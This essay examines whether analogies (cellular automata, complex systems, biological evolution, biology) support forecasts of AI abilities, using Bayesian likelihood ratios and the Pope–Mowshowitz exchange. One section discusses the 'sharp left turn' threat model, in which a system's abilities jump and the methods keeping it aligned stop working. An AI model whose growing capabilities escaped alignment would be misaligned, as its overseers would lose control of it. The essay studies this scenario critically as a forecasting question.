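The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the general form of an argument from analogy. Two systems, the source and the target, are alike in some known respects, and the source has a further feature. The conclusion is that the target has this feature too. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid noted that, like the earth, other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit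 them.

Counting similarities is not enough to tell whether such an argument works, because a similarity may be irrelevant to the prediction. "Is the same colour as" follows the same logic as "is the same length as". In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather.

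In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for using an analogy with one system (the source) to make a prediction about another (the target). The two systems must have observable similarities, so sharing the same mathematics is not enough. In the source, the shared features must be causally related to the feature we predict in the target. And the target must not be known to lack anything essential to the source. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones. When they found that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed the third condition, since conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

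Hesse's conditions exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as colour, a crooked path and the ability to melt metals. Sharp points attract laboratory electricity, so Franklin suggested that they would also attract lightning. Nobody knew of a causal connection between the twelve shared properties and attraction to sharp points.

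The philosopher Paul Bartha has a more flexible test with two requirements. The arguer must state how the shared features are connected to the further feature in the source, whether by cause, correlation or mathematical proof. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would break it.

John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any list of conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks a particular fact about the systems justifies each inference. For example, Galileo saw bright points on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and joined the lit area, as sunlit mountaintops do at sunrise on earth, so Galileo inferred that the moon has mountains. The inference works because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows in the same way on both bodies.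 Norton says Galileo could equally have compared the moon to a person's head turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first.

On this view, the way to find out how good an analogy is is to investigate the fact behind it. Engineers have done this with the Reynolds analogy, which holds that a fluid in a pipe loses momentum and heat to the walls by the same mechanism. If so, then

$$\frac{f}{8} = St,$$

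where $f$ measures friction and $St$ measures the transfer of heat. This would be very useful, because friction is much easier to measure. Experiments show that the equation is a fairly poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow, and that it fails for turbulent liquids and for smooth flow. No list of similarities between heat and momentum could have told the engineers this.

Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that there is no universal formula for good analogies. But sometimes the fact that would justify an inference is what people are trying to find out, and until they do, Norton's advice gives them little help in judging the analogy.

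The simple-rules argument does badly by any of these standards when it is used to make predictions about AI. It relies on automata and networks both having simple rules, but some automata produce gliders and others with equally simple rules don't. The argument therefore fails Bartha's first requirement even before automata are compared with networks. A critical difference is that a language model takes much of its structure from its training data. Norton would ask which fact about a particular network justifies the conclusion that it will learn to add. The simplicity of its rules can't be that fact, because networks that never learn to add have equally simple rules.

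### Havlík's comparison with other sciences

Havlík makes a fuller comparison between neural networks and the complex systems studied in physics, chemistry and biology. He writes that when a network suddenly becomes able to solve some kind of mathematical problem and nobody knows why, we can guess "by analogy with similar situations in other areas of science" that the contributions of many neurons have combined into a behaviour of the whole. He concludes that the abilities of networks are genuinely emergent.

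The main features he cites are a large number of simple parts, nonlinearity (the output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs) and great sensitivity to starting values. The weather has all three. Edward Lorenz found that dropping a few decimal places from the numbers in a weather model could completely change its forecast. Yet the weather can't do arithmetic, and neither can a network with random weights, even though it has as many parts as a trained network and the same nonlinear units. These features help explain why a system is complex and hard to predict, but that is different from explaining why it has a particular ability.

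Nonlinearity has the best claim to do more. Havlík points out that without it, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one. Such a network could not even tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Its output would have the form $g(x_1, x_2) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, and whatever the weights,

$$g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0).$$

The right answers are 0 and 0 on the left and 1 and 1 on the right, so the equation would require 0 to equal 2. Two units that replace negative totals with zero are enough to solve the problem:

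$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2) - 2\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

This gives 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are on. (Rule 90 does the same with a cell's two neighbours.) Nonlinearity is therefore necessary for some abilities, but it doesn't guarantee any of them, because they also depend on the weights. If we change the 2 in the formula to a 1, the same two units instead compute whether *at least* one input is on.

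Havlík's best reply to critics of emergence is that emergence is a matter of what happens inside a network and does not depend on the network's size, the scoring method or the prompt. If developers had built only very large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, so nobody could call the large models' abilities emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition. The abilities would still have arisen in the same way, which is a good objection to defining emergence by size.

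The reply doesn't help anyone forecast abilities, though. Havlík himself thinks it is practically impossible to predict when a network will reach the state in which an ability appears.

Havlík also quotes researchers who compare scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules. This comparison is more useful to a forecaster, because it suggests looking for formulas that ignore the details of a network. But the reason to trust a scaling law is that it has fitted the measurements, and the comparison to gases adds no evidence for it.

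### How much a fact should change a forecast

Probability theory offers a way to check whether a fact supports a prediction. Let $A$ be the claim that a model will gain some ability, and $E$ a piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. If the two are equal, the evidence doesn't change how probable the claim is.

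Suppose a forecaster gives a planned model a 30% chance of learning to find errors in mathematical proofs. Someone then tells her that simple rules can yield complexity, and shows her how Rule 110 can carry out any computation. Both facts would hold whether or not the model will learn to find errors, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 30%, even if she is shown a hundred more automata.

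Suppose she now briefly trains a small model on the task, and it makes good progress. She thinks this would happen 60% of the time if the large model were going to gain the ability, and 20% of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such forecasts, 30 would concern large models that gain the ability, and the small model would make good progress in 18 of those. The other 70 would concern large models that don't gain it, and the small model would make good progress in 14 of those. So if she sees good progress, the chance that the large model will gain the ability is 18 out of 32, or 56%.

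The Rule 110 example can still raise the estimate of someone who thought that simple rules made the ability impossible, which is the defensive use of the argument. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure of this, and would otherwise give the model a 30% chance of having the ability. The sceptic's overall estimate is then 0.2 × 30%, or 6%. If Rule 110 completely removes the worry about simplicity, the estimate should rise to 30%. Raising it further would require evidence about the model itself.

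Likelihood ratios are hard to estimate in practice, and careful people may disagree about them. But it is often easy to see that a ratio is close to 1, which is enough to dismiss many of the analogies people use in forecasts.

### Steinhardt's forecast of qualitative change

Jacob Steinhardt, who organised the forecasting competitions that CSET describes, used analogy in 2022 to support a more modest prediction. His blog series *More Is Different for AI* argues that we should expect qualitatively new kinds of behaviour as machine-learning systems grow, but it doesn't deduce any particular ability from this.

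Steinhardt's main evidence in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* is four earlier changes. The idea of statistical translation dates from 1949, but IBM published its first model only in 1988, as storage was becoming cheap enough to hold the necessary text (a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990). Faster hardware made very deep networks practical by about 2015. GPT-3 showed strong in-context learning in 2020, and researchers discovered grokking in 2021. Since the gaps between these changes were getting shorter, Steinhardt thought that simply extrapolating trends was self-defeating, because extrapolating this pattern would itself predict that other trends will break.

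Steinhardt admitted that the list was probably biased towards recent and memorable cases, and offered to bet on further changes. Four cases are not many, so in an *Appendix* he also looked at other sciences and found that such changes are very common, above all in biology. A fruit fly's eye, for example, has 16,000 cells, and its vision is close to the minimum for detecting objects. This survey changed his views about as much as the four AI cases put together.

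His analogy is better than the one with cellular automata because he states how the two cases are connected. Evolution and gradient descent both put simple parts together in complicated ways that happen to work, and having more parts makes new arrangements possible. This is a reason to expect new behaviour from larger networks that one would not expect from a larger grid in the Game of Life. But his prediction is hard to prove wrong, because "qualitatively different" is vague and almost any five years of AI research would include something that qualifies.

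Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some evidence about what happened next. It fitted various curves to four measures of progress. On three of them, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models, which first arrived in September 2024, scored higher than ordinary ones from the start, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast.

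The best ordinary models had been gaining 6 points a year on Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities. Epoch AI puts the pace since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year. The best ordinary model in September 2024 scored about 133. At the old pace, the top score would have reached about 143 by June 2026, but the best model at that point scored 162.

So Steinhardt was right that an important trend would break. But the break was partly a change of method, since it came with heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering, and models that write out their reasoning. It was also uneven across the four measures. The three that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reward the right ones. The fourth, WeirdML, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed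 no acceleration, although Epoch had little early data for it. A forecaster could not have learned to expect this pattern from the eyes of fruit flies.

This index gives less support to Steinhardt's suggestion that trends would break more and more often, because the best scores rose in nearly a straight line from September 2024 to mid-2026.

In a later post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt relied on mechanisms instead. He proposed that an ability will probably emerge if it would help a model lower its training loss, and that complex heuristics tend to replace simpler ones as models get larger and train on more and better data. The first principle can give a likelihood ratio other than 1, because it separates abilities that help with prediction from abilities that don't. A forecaster who learns that an ability would greatly improve a model's predictions has a reason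 to raise her estimate that this particular ability will emerge.

### Human evolution and sudden gains in AI

Evolution took millions of years to produce our ancestors' abilities, and then human civilisation developed in a tiny fraction of that time. Some people who worry about AI expect training to lead to a similar break, which they call the *sharp left turn*. An AI system's abilities would suddenly become much more general, and the methods that had kept it aligned with human values would stop working.

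Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a specific cause which AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but they pass on their genes and almost nothing of what they have learned. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Humans also pass on knowledge through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

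AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than training billions of small ones and deleting them. Pope argues that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we can't use evolution to predict how fast AI will progress. Pope gives the example of a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run the company use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn little from it about the risk of explosions.

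Pope accepts that AI systems might sharply speed up AI progress by doing AI research or by seeking out new data to train on. But these mechanisms are different from culture, and Pope expects them to produce a less abrupt change than culture did.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this reasoning in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people still acted mostly to spread their genes, we would surely find that reassuring about AI, so what really happened must be at least slight evidence for concern. He also thinks that AI systems that do research and gather their own training data would be closely analogous to humans creating culture.

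Pope replied in terms of likelihoods. According to the original argument for a sharp left turn, general features of learning processes caused the human jump and will cause one in AI. On this argument, the human jump was almost certain if such a general cause exists and almost impossible if it doesn't. Pope agrees that the jump was almost certain with a general cause, but thinks it was almost certain without one too, because culture was enough to produce it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how likely the human jump was without a general cause. The table shows how much this probability matters, again with invented figures. It starts from a 30% chance that a general cause exists and assumes that the human jump was certain if it does.

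| Chance of the human jump without a general cause | Chance of a general cause, given the jump |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 35% |
| 100% | 30% |

The bottom row shows Pope's position. The row above is for someone who is 80% sure of Pope's account and thinks a general cause is the only alternative. For that person, human evolution raises the chance only from 30% to 35%. "No evidence" is therefore slightly too strong unless one is certain what caused the human jump, but Pope's argument can still remove most of the evidence.

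By the end of the exchange, Mowshowitz accepted that if the human jump was bound to happen for reasons we understand, we should discuss those reasons instead of citing the jump. He added that most people would not have found the reasons obvious without the example. Pope suggested studying part of the problem directly by choosing an alignment method and a recent advance in capabilities at random, applying both to a model, and seeing whether the advance makes the method less effective. The result could support either side without any appeal to human evolution.

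Pope accepts some inferences from biology. For example, a human brain needs far less training data than GPT-4 did, so a far more data-efficient learning system must be possible.

### Analogies that suggest experiments

An analogy that doesn't support a prediction can still give researchers an idea to test. Chris Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) collects such analogies. Olah calls them speculative and recommends taking them with "a big grain of salt", but also finds them "generative", meaning that they suggest new things to look for inside a network.

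Separately trained networks often develop the same internal features, which resembles convergent evolution, such as bats and dolphins evolving echolocation independently. The comparison suggests that researchers could train several networks and check which features appear every time and which only sometimes. Olah notes that the parallel is loose. Echolocation is an ability, whereas a repeated feature is part of a network's internal machinery, so it is more like two species independently coming to use the same chemical.

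Another analogy compares a network to an ecosystem in which features compete like species. On this view, GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic might mean that the better of two competing internal strategies had displaced the other. Nanda and colleagues later saw something similar when their small network switched from memorised answers to a general method. Their evidence came from measuring the network and didn't depend on the ecosystem analogy. It also doesn't show that the same thing happened in GPT-3.

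Biologists who study how genes switch one another on and off look for small recurring patterns of connection called circuit motifs. Olah reports that motifs can make the early stages of some vision networks up to 50 times simpler to describe. In one network, the circuit that recognises dogs' heads facing left or right resembles a genetic "toggle switch", in which each of two elements suppresses the other.

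An analogy can lead people to look for the wrong thing. Nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and they searched the colours of that light for the patterns such vibrations would produce. Quantum mechanics later provided the real explanation. Olah reduces this risk by pointing out where comparisons fail. For example, many of the biologists' methods for finding motifs rely on each gene affecting only a few others, but neurons in an artificial network usually have far more connections, so researchers can't apply those methods unchanged.
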